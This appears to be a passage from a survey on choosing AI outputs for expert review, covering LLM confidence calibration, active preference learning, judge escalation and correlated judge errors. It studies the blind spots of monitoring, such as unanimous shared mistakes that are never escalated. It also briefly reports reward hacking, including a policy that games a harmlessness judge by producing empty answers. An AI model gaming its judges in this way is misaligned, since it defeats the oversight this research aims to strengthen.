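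### How well confidence predicts errors

Models' stated confidence is usually too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models, in which average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest ones. In the hardest version of a test on predicting a person's age at death, average confidence was 34% and the true chance of success was 10%. A rule such as "review everything below 80%" would therefore send too many easy answers to experts and too few hard ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated than chat models on the age test.

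ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and used the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 90% costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five models did worse than the guessing baseline.

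For choosing outputs, calibration matters less than whether wrong answers have lower confidence scores than right ones. If a policy's confidence is 98% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong, it is badly calibrated, but ranking its answers from least to most confident would still put every error first. Scores that are always 98% can't rank the answers.

Two newer models differed greatly in how many of their errors came with lower stated confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. With irrelevant documents in the folder, Anthropic's Fable 5 stated less than 90% confidence for 37 of its 118 answers with a usable score. Those 37 included 14 of its 23 errors, while a random 37 would include about seven. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated less than 90% for only five answers.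 Four of those were wrong, but its other 22 errors were among the remaining 118 answers, which had an average stated confidence of 98%. The test is small, and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so I would not treat these results as stable properties of the two models.

A model's confidence also depends on how developers ask for it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked for it, when the answer appeared as the model's own. Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration and takes almost no extra effort.

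### How training changes calibration

The first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token, tends to produce good calibration. Suppose that on some type of question, 70% of a model's samples give its most common answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the answer's probability would reduce the training loss, so training should remove the mismatch if the change is easy to learn. In more than 650 tests, Nakkiran and colleagues found that sample agreement was well calibrated for nearly all models with only this first stage of training, provided they answered directly.

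Later training often makes a model's probabilities less accurate, because a reward for good answers does nothing to keep them accurate. In one family of models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, the version trained further on example answers was still fairly well calibrated, while the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics. Sometimes the most common answer was almost always right even though only a modest share of the samples gave it, so choosing outputs by low agreement would have sent many correct answers for review.

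Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can also raise a model's confidence in wrong answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during this training. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so a selection rule has smaller differences in confidence to use when choosing outputs for review.

The model may still contain some of the lost information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activations contained a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, which was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

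Developers can also train for calibration directly. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), such training cut the rate of errors with a stated confidence above 0.5 by more than a factor of ten. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead rewards correct answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods lowered accuracy, but *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that its own method improved both accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code.

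All this training needs a way to tell which answers are right. The faulty code in the invented pool passes its tests, so if the reward came from those tests, calibration training would teach the policy to be more confident in that code.

### Mistakes that repeat every time

Tan and colleagues studied wrong answers that a model gives every time. They called an error *self-consistent* if the model's most probable answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They measured the chance that semantic entropy is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The chance was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, because those never vary in meaning while right answers sometimes do.

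P(True) did somewhat better on self-consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75. Among the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models tested, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. These models are now old. The sampling settings also kept answers fairly similar, so more varied sampling might have split some of the groups of matching answers, though counting answers still can't flag an error that appears in every sample.

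The rules for requesting reference answers have the same limitation. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, they all receive the same reward whether or not anyone supplies the right answer. Every advantage is then zero, and so is the corrective advantage gap. Even if the gap were known exactly, CARE would give no reason to request the reference answer. The correlation that Yi and colleagues use also needs at least one correct attempt.

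An expert who sees a wrong answer that the policy keeps repeating could still write a correction for the policy to learn from, or stop the answer from reaching a user. A different model may help find such answers. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer.

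## Why uncertainty often fails to beat random selection

Christiano and colleagues found that choosing comparisons by ensemble variance sometimes made their policies worse. In later trials, uncertainty-based rules often did little or no better than random selection. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some with much better evidence than others.

### Ensembles built on one pretrained model

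In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested ensembles on comparisons of machine-written summaries. They had reason to want fewer labels because, at five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years.

The pool held 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, which people had labelled for an earlier project. Each reward model started as a copy of the same 417-million-parameter language model, plus a new final layer with random starting weights. Training then adjusted the whole network. To make the models differ more, each one trained on a random half of the comparisons, with double weight.

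The system collected 4,096 labels, each time drawing 16 comparisons at random and picking one of them to label. Gleave and Irving tried uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance and *Thompson sampling*, which draws one member of the ensemble at random and picks the item with the highest reward under that member.

Over five runs, none of these methods predicted people's choices significantly better than random selection did. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and also on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data. But there was little accuracy to gain, since even a model trained on the full dataset agreed with the human label only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

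To check whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on all the comparisons. They then knew the true probability of each label and could measure the ensemble's error on every comparison. If the uncertainty estimates were good, the error would be largest where the ensemble's members disagreed most. The rank correlation between disagreement and error (0 for no relation, 1 for identical order) was about 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest they found. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so good calibration did not guarantee that disagreement was a reliable guide to error.

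Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model, but they did not pretrain several language models separately to test this. Starting from a pretrained model also lets a reward model learn from few labels, so there may be a trade-off between learning quickly and estimating uncertainty well. Zhou and Biyik provide some indirect support for the explanation, since their ensembles of small networks, trained from scratch, clearly gained from choosing their pairs. But they used simulated control tasks, which differ from summarization in many other ways.

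Selection can still work with a shared starting model. The greedy rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* beat random selection with a single frozen language model, because it calculates margins of error from the labelled pairs instead of using an ensemble. Developers can also force the members of an ensemble to differ. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) put 100 heads on one language model and added to each a *prior network*, a small network with random weights that stay fixed during training. Each head learns to compensate for its prior network where there are labels, but elsewhere the random outputs remain, so the heads disagree. Choosing pairs by the variance across these heads worked well, though the experiment also changed much else about the training.

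### Noisy labels

Gleave and Irving attribute the failure of uncertainty sampling to noise, because the method also selects comparisons on which people disagree. In their data, ambiguity varied widely between comparisons and was often large enough to mask uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, provided more direct evidence from the same Reddit comparisons. Their selection rule, BAL-PM, adds an uncertainty score to a diversity score. The reward model learned much more slowly when the uncertainty score was total entropy than when it was mutual information, which discounts ambiguity. They note that people labelling this kind of data typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time.

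Noise can't be the whole explanation, because ensemble variance also gives less weight to ambiguous items, and it too failed to beat random selection. A rule that avoids ambiguous items still needs a good estimate of what the model doesn't know.

### Easy tasks and pools with nothing rare

Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, tested seven possible reasons for the mixed results of Christiano and colleagues:

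1. The reward model continues from its old parameters after each batch instead of starting afresh.
2. The batches are too large.
3. The selection score is the wrong one.
4. The method of estimating uncertainty is the wrong one.
5. The uncertainty estimates are poor, whatever the method.
6. The reward model is too easy to learn.
7. Informative behaviour is too rare to appear among the candidates.

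Most of the experiments used CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. A program that knew the true reward compared short clips, and Clarke counted how many labels the system needed to solve the task.

Training the reward model from scratch helped BALD, but it also helped random selection. Clarke then tried four selection scores with an ensemble, and BALD with dropout. None differed significantly from random selection over 20 runs, which is evidence against the third and fourth explanations, at least for this task.

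Random selection did much worse when Clarke added copies to the pool. The system drew 50 pairs of clips and added 50 copies of one pair, so about half of all random picks were copies. BALD needed about as many labels as it did without the copies. Once one copy had a label, labeling the others would add little information, and the ensemble's estimates were good enough to reflect this.

The estimates were less reliable in other respects. CartPole took only about 30 labels to solve, and Clarke suspects that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are unreliable after so few. Clarke cites the average mutual information in the pool, which should have been lower with the copies because most of them soon became uninformative. Instead, it was 0.16 with the copies and 0.06 without them. This is indirect evidence from four runs, but it suggests that a small labeling budget may run out before the uncertainty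 estimates become useful.

The second environment was a grid of 16 squares in which an agent had to reach a goal. In the easy version, 17% of clips of random movement reached the goal, so about 28% of random pairs included exactly one clip that did. BALD did not beat random selection here, though Clarke ran this test only once.

Clarke then put a square of lava near the goal, with a penalty for stepping on it. About 1% of clips now had a positive reward, 4% had a negative one, and nothing notable happened in the other 95%. Averaged over three runs, BALD and a rule based on the ensemble's standard deviation both needed fewer labels than random selection. This is the clearest evidence that whether uncertainty beats random selection depends on the pool, although the versions with and without lava also differed in clip length.

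The share of useful pairs in the pool limits how much any selection rule can gain. If 28% of pairs are useful, even a perfect rule can find only 3.6 times as many as random selection, compared with 50 times as many if 2% are useful. Scoring only part of the pool lowers this limit. Clarke's system considered ten candidates for each label, so it could find at most ten times as many useful pairs as random selection. Gleave and Irving's system could find at most 16 times as many.

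If the useful behaviour never appears among the candidates, no rule can select it. In the Atari driving game Enduro, for example, a policy that moves at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so an annotator comparing its clips sees almost no good driving.

Gleave and Irving acknowledge that judging summaries is a narrow task and that random selection may work unusually well on it. Their pool may have resembled the easy grid, with useful comparisons so common that searching for them helped little.

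### Batches of near-copies

In Clarke's experiments, BALD also needed more labels to solve CartPole when it chose ten pairs at a time than when it chose one at a time, and the same was true in the lava grid. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) gives the standard explanation, which is that taking the highest-scoring items as a batch ignores the overlap between their labels.

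Melo and colleagues found severe repetition in the Reddit data. The pool had about 92,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 different posts, so each post appeared six or seven times on average. When BALD chose batches of 320 comparisons, only about 70% of the posts in a batch were different. In its first batch, some posts appeared more than ten times.

BAL-PM discourages this by favouring posts unlike those already chosen. With the settings that Melo and colleagues used, the score for a comparison is

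score = I + 0.01 × (log D − ψ(n + 1))

I is the mutual information from an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model. D is the distance from the post to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the language model's embedding space, so it is large for unusual posts. The count n is the number of posts within that distance that are already in the labelled set or the current batch. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. The first such neighbour raises ψ(n + 1) by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3.

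Suppose two comparisons have the same D. The first has a mutual information of 0.05 and three chosen neighbours, and the second has a mutual information of 0.04 and none. The three neighbours lower the first comparison's score by 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 0.018, to 0.032, which is below the second's 0.04. BALD would pick the first comparison, but BAL-PM picks the second. The system can quickly update n after every pick, while the mutual information stays fixed until the experts' labels come back.

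BAL-PM matched random selection with about 33% fewer labels on unseen Reddit posts and about 68% fewer on news articles. BALD alone was no better than random selection on Reddit, though it helped on news. Removing either the uncertainty score or the diversity score made BAL-PM worse. With language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still needed 31 to 33% fewer labels on Reddit, while BALD gave no benefit.

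This is good evidence that repetition was holding BALD back, but a real project might save less. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* points out that methods that add diversity usually have settings to tune for each dataset, while a project collects its labels only once. Melo and colleagues tuned their settings and decided when to stop training using a separate set of 33,083 labelled comparisons, more than the 24,000 collected using the rule. A team starting without labels would have to guess the settings.

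The percentages also make the improvement look larger than it is. The reward model's average loss on Reddit stayed mostly between 0.61 and 0.63, compared with 0.69 for guessing. When a learning curve is this flat, a small drop in loss can take thousands of extra labels. Melo and colleagues did not train policies on their reward models, so it is unclear whether the difference would matter in practice.

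Repetition probably explains less of Gleave and Irving's result, because their system drew a new random set of 16 comparisons for every label. Posts could still recur, but one post could not easily fill a batch. A limit of one comparison per post would have prevented BALD's exact repeats without tuning, but BALD could still have chosen different posts about similar problems.

### Strong models that need little steering

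*Random Is Hard to Beat* used more recent language models and trained policies directly. The policy wrote several answers to each prompt, a judge chose the better answer in each selected pair, and the policy trained on those choices with DPO before writing new answers. The selection rule was Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage method, which keeps high-entropy prompts and then picks pairs with a large margin.

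The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to three versions of GPT-5. They ran each combination three times and measured how often the judge preferred a model's answers after training to its answers before, and how much its accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

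Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The table shows some of the largest differences in both directions and the result for the full GPT-5 model.

| Task, judge and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
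| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| General instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| General instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

The benchmark changes are in percentage points, and the large drops come from policies that collapsed. One Gemma-2B policy, trained with a safety-focused reward model called Beaver as its judge, wrote shorter and shorter answers until all 16 sampled answers were empty. Its win rate was still above 70%, presumably because an empty answer can't be harmful.

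The selection rule did help prevent collapses in Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. The researchers suggest that it may make fragile training more stable, even though it does not produce more improvement from the same number of labels. But the protection was unreliable, as the last row of the table shows. Average benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine points in six combinations with random selection and in three with the rule. Runs varied so much that a single collapsed run out of three could account for most of these drops.

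One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them also took 20.2 times as long with the rule (181 seconds) as with random selection (9 seconds). The extra computation is a strong objection to the rule when a judge supplies the labels, but it matters much less when a physician does, because three minutes on one processor usually cost far less than a single expert comparison.

The researchers offer two explanations for the result. First, modern models may already have most of the abilities they need, so preference training mainly adjusts their style, which they can learn from many different pairs. Second, random pairs may be informative enough because the policy's latest answers are all relevant to its current behaviour. *RewardUQ* found that the starting model mattered more than the uncertainty method, which is consistent with the first explanation.

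However, the trial doesn't isolate either cause. A better test would apply the same rule to weak and strong models trained in the same way. The policies also had plenty to learn in some cases, since random selection raised the win rate to about 85% in two of the three harmlessness tests with GPT-5-mini. The selection rule may have failed in those tests because it was poor, not because the models needed little training.

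The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters. They add that methods which promote diversity might behave differently, and that it is hard to predict how selection would affect much larger models. The method they tested did not use an ensemble, and its second stage picks pairs the policy is confident about. The result is therefore strong evidence against this method, but weaker evidence against choosing pairs by how little the model knows about them.

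### Choosing among fresh outputs

Some of the better results for selection come from systems that keep asking about the policy's current behaviour. Feng, Jiang and colleagues, in *DUO* (2025), argue that labels on behaviour the policy has abandoned do little to improve it. Their method, for simulated robots, combines three steps:

1. It samples past behaviour, favouring sequences of actions that the current policy would be likely to repeat, and cuts them into pairs of clips.
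2. It discards every pair on which all three members of an ensemble predict the same winner, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probabilities.
3. It groups the most uncertain pairs by how the predicted rewards of the two clips differ over time, and sends the most typical pair from each group for labelling.

Suppose the three members give one pair probabilities of 0.55, 0.7 and 0.95, and give another pair 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The first pair's probabilities are further apart, but the second step keeps the second pair and discards the first, because every member predicts the same winner for the first. This step would also discard any confident error that all three members share.

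With the same number of labels, DUO did better than five other training methods on most of seven walking and manipulation tasks, averaged over five runs. Removing any one of DUO's three parts made it worse, which is a more useful result because the other methods differed from DUO in other ways too. In a small test with a real person, a four-legged robot learned from 150 comparisons to stand and wave a hind leg, and it succeeded in all ten attempts. A robot trained with an earlier method could hardly stand. Feng and colleagues have not tested DUO on language models.

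Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested selection on Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 answers, giving 120 possible pairs. The system labels the pair with the highest variance across the 100 heads, and updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. Each prompt appears only once, so a batch can't fill up with pairs from the same prompt.

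With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels by the ordinary method, which collects all its comparisons from the original model before training. This tenfold saving comes partly from updating the policy as labels arrive and from a change to the training formula that prevents collapse. A version with the same updates but random pairs also did much better than the ordinary method. Choosing pairs by variance improved on that version, so selection helped, but by less than a factor of ten. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels by extending the curves well beyond their data.

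One of their examples shows why random pairs can waste labels here. The policy was asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, and it answered "Positive." in one sample and "Positive sentiment." in another. The reward model would learn almost nothing from a comparison of these two. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the expert's choice shows which answer fits the comment better.

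These results seem to conflict with those of Melikidze and colleagues, who found that choosing the most uncertain comparison led to a worse policy than random selection. One possible reason is that they trained their policy directly on the chosen pairs, whether or not the two answers differed much in quality. Asghari and colleagues use the uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then train the policy mostly on the answers this model scores highest and lowest. The policy therefore trains on contrasting answers even if the labelled pairs are close in quality.

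The labels in this experiment came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its choices between answers were partly random but always based on the same preference scale. A group of experts would be less consistent, so the savings with human labels could be smaller.

### When selection should pay

A selection rule is most likely to beat random selection when useful items are rare but present in the pool. An organisation can check this by having experts label 200 random outputs. If 60 of the labels contradict the reward model, random selection already finds plenty of mistakes. If only four do, a good ranking could find many more, and the organisation can check where each selection rule ranks those four. Four cases are too few to choose between two similar rules, but a rule that ranks all four near the bottom is a poor candidate.

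The random labels also give the ensemble training data before its disagreement is used to select outputs. Clarke's results suggest that about 30 labels are too few even for a simple task, and Melo and colleagues started with 320. If the whole budget is only a few hundred labels, little of it may be left by the time the estimates are useful. With a larger budget, the organisation can check on held-out labels whether the ensemble's errors are larger where its members disagree. If the correlation is close to zero, selecting by disagreement takes more work than random selection without improving on it, and may bias the sample.

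The selection method should limit repetition within each batch, and the pool should include recent outputs if the labels will train the current policy. Choosing which answers to the same prompt to compare looks especially promising, because many random pairs differ only in wording.

Selecting by uncertainty is also worth the extra work only when labels are expensive enough. Yang and colleagues estimated that lawyers cost $16 a judgement. At that price, needing 2,000 labels instead of 3,000 would save $16,000, which could pay for a great deal of computation. When a language-model judge supplies the labels, labelling more random pairs may be cheaper.

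## Disagreement between judges and between judge and policy

If language-model judges already grade an organisation's outputs, the organisation can use their disagreements to choose which ones experts review. People use "disagreement" for three different review triggers, each pointing to a different problem.

The most familiar kind of disagreement is a split vote among several judges. In the invented pool, three judges vote 2–1 on the joke (B) and the drug question (C) and 3–0 on everything else, so an expert with time for two outputs reads B and C. A split vote may indicate a hard question, a vague rubric or a bias in one judge. When every judge makes the same mistake, as with the faulty code (D), the vote is unanimous and the expert doesn't read the output.

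A judge can also disagree with the policy. Suppose the policy recommends taking the drug in C with food in six of ten samples and on an empty stomach in four, but a judge prefers the empty-stomach answer. Either the policy's more frequent answer is wrong or the judge is. If the judge's preferences are training the policy, the conflict needs attention early, because a mistaken judge will make the policy less likely to give a good answer that it already tends to give.

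The third trigger is uncertainty in a lightweight reward model, which causes the system to call a stronger judge. For example, a reward model trained mostly on chat may be uncertain which of two programs is better, while a judge that works through the code finds a bug in one of them. Such cases show what the reward model's training data don't cover. But the system usually accepts the stronger judge's verdict, so no expert sees the pair.

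### Conflicts between the judge and the policy

This trigger has had the least testing. In the closest study, *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained policies and reward models on Stack Exchange questions. Two policies of different quality answered 1,000 prompts, and both people and the best reward model chose the better answer in each pair. The reward model disagreed with people on 35 to 40% of the pairs, although it had done well on its standard test. Some of these pairs are probably ambiguous cases on which people would also disagree with each other.

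Lu and colleagues then looked for prompts where the reward model's mistakes would affect training most. Their score, SEAM, multiplies the size of each mistake by the probability that the policy writes the answer in question:

score = Σ P(bad answer) × max(reward of bad answer − reward of reference answer, 0)

A bad answer that earns 2 points too many and has a probability of 0.3 adds 0.6. One that earns 5 points too many but has a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.05, because the policy would hardly ever write it. In practice, the probabilities are adjusted for length.

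Leaving out the prompts with the worst scores improved the trained policy by 4.5%. This is nearly the opposite of expert review, because it leaves the reward model's mistakes uncorrected and gives the policy no training on those prompts. Computing the score also requires a reference answer known to be better. Nobody appears to have tested whether experts would find more errors in pairs that a judge and a policy rank in opposite orders than in randomly selected pairs.

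The value of a disagreement between judge and policy depends on which model is more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used language models to mark other models' multiple-choice answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it shared with them. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself. Selecting outputs on which a weak judge disagrees with the policy may therefore send experts many good answers, and it misses the mistakes that judge and policy share.

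### Trust or Escalate

A single judge can also decline to decide when it is unsure. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, developed a way to set the threshold for this with a statistical guarantee. The method has three steps:

1. The judge sees five comparisons with one person's choices, then gives a probability for each answer in a new pair. It does this again with examples from four other people. The average probability of the favoured answer is the judge's confidence. Jung and colleagues call the method *simulated annotators*.
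2. People label a *calibration set*, usually of 500 comparisons. The system starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it gradually. At each threshold, it counts how often the judge's confident verdicts contradict the human majority and calculates an upper limit for the true rate. It stops before this limit exceeds the target.
3. The judge decides new comparisons that are above the threshold. The rest go to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the last judge is also unsure, the comparison gets no verdict.

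Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement between the judge and people. At one threshold, the judge disagrees with people on 10 of 200 comparisons, or 5%. The upper limit, with 90% confidence, is 7.6%, so the search continues. At the next threshold, they disagree on 27 of 300, or 9%. That rate is below the target, but the upper limit is 11.5%, so the system keeps the earlier threshold.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set,

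P(judge agrees with the human majority, given that it decides) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the target rate of disagreement and δ is the allowed chance of missing the target. Jung and colleagues set δ to 0.1. The main assumption is that the calibration comparisons are independent random draws from the same population as the new ones.

The experiments used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as successive judges, and each was repeated with 1,000 random divisions of the data. In the table, "observed rate" is a simpler method that uses GPT-4 alone and sets the threshold without the upper limit.

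| Data and target agreement | Method | Comparisons decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 90% | GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| Reddit summaries, 90% | Observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Reddit summaries, 90% | Trust or Escalate | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat answers, 85% | GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| Chat answers, 85% | Observed rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
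| Chat answers, 85% | Trust or Escalate | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The upper limit made the method much more reliable with almost no loss of coverage. These judges are several generations old, but the procedure works with any judge whose confidence predicts agreement reasonably well.

The simulated annotators seem to improve confidence estimates mostly by varying the prompt, and little by imitating particular people. When GPT-4 judged chat answers in another dataset, they reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095, but the gap also fell to 0.113 when the example choices were random. Using five simulated annotators instead of one raised the share of chat comparisons decided from 60.9% to 63.2%, at more than four times the cost.

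For an organisation with few experts, the larger problem is the number of comparisons the judges leave undecided. Of 100,000 comparisons like those of the Reddit summaries, the judges would decide about 55,700 and leave 44,300 undecided. Ten experts who together review 720 items a day would need two months to read the undecided ones, so the organisation still needs a way to choose among them. The undecided comparisons are also more subjective. On chat answers, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority label for undecided comparisons, compared with 90.2% for decided ones.

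The guarantee also allows up to 5,570 of the decided comparisons to contradict the human majority, and none of these would go to an expert. They could all come from one topic, because the guarantee covers only the average over everything the judge decides. Agreement with the majority also doesn't mean much where people are divided. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of judges for software tasks such as summarising code, found that pooling human labels often makes judges appear to match or surpass people when the human raters disagree.

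Jung and colleagues also calibrated the method on answers from one group of models and tested it on answers from other models. It still met its target more than 90% of the time. Training a policy against the judge could cause a more harmful change in the data, though, because it can lead to reward hacking.

### Asking a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) call a stronger judge during reinforcement learning, when thousands of comparisons need quick answers. Their reward model takes two answers as input and predicts the difference in reward. They trained it from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 pairs. The judge is DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

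The reward model's uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ φᵀ Σ φ)

The list φ contains features of the prompt and both answers, λ is a scaling factor, and Σ is the inverse of the training pairs' Fisher information plus a small constant. The score u is close to 1 for pairs like those in the training data and higher for unfamiliar ones. The system also divides the predicted reward difference by u. If λφᵀΣφ is 0.96, then u is 1.4 and a difference of 2.8 shrinks to 2.

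If u is below a threshold, the system uses the reward model's prediction. Otherwise DeepSeek-R1 picks the better answer or declares a tie, and its verdict replaces the prediction. A near tie between familiar answers doesn't trigger a call to DeepSeek-R1, because the tie may come from genuine ambiguity, which a stronger judge can't remove.

Xu and colleagues compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge, using two tests of reward models. RM-Bench is the harder test because many of its worse answers have a more attractive style than the better ones.

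| Test | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The reward model alone scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, while DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%. Choosing pairs by uncertainty closed 86% of the gap between them on RewardBench with 42.5% of the judge calls. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but choosing by uncertainty still scored higher than random selection at equal running time. In about 540 seconds, it reached 90.6% on RewardBench, compared with 89.1% for random selection.

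Selecting by uncertainty worked more clearly here than in most trials that used it to choose training labels. One likely reason is that the judge's verdict immediately replaces a doubtful prediction, whereas a training label helps only if the model learns something that applies to other outputs. Many of the test pairs also differed from the reward model's training data, so the model made many errors that uncertainty could reveal.

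Some of the reward model's confident errors were not sent to the judge. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the reward model was right only 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Sending 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised accuracy on that part to 65.3%, well below the 78.9% that DeepSeek-R1 achieved alone. Many of the reward model's remaining errors must have been on pairs that resembled its training data.

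Sending uncertain comparisons to a judge had a small effect on the policy trained by Xu and colleagues, who used about 20,000 prompts with four answers each. When the judge received the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 28.1% to 29.8%. With a random 17.5%, it rose to 28.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, the win rates were 25.4% with no judge calls, 26.5% with selection by uncertainty and 26.0% with random selection. With fewer calls, random selection did worse on Arena-Hard than no calls, which suggests that differences of about a point may be chance.

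Xu and colleagues did not use the judge's verdicts to retrain the reward model, so it would be just as unsure about similar pairs later. They suggest training on the verdicts and sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, but they tested neither.

### How shared mistakes weaken a panel

A panel's agreement is reassuring only if its judges tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each err on 10% of answers. All three are wrong on 0.1% of answers (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent, but on 10% if their errors coincide completely. In 100,000 answers, that is 100 unanimous mistakes in the first case and 10,000 in the second, and a rule that selects only split votes would send none of them to an expert.

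Different models often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

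Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy, since two good models agree often simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time. If they instead agree 94% of the time, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. The full measure, CAPA, also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer. Across 130 models, similarity increased with accuracy.

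Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. The link between similarity and scores is a correlation, and they note that showing cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

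Two 2026 studies convert the overlap into a number of *effective votes*. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

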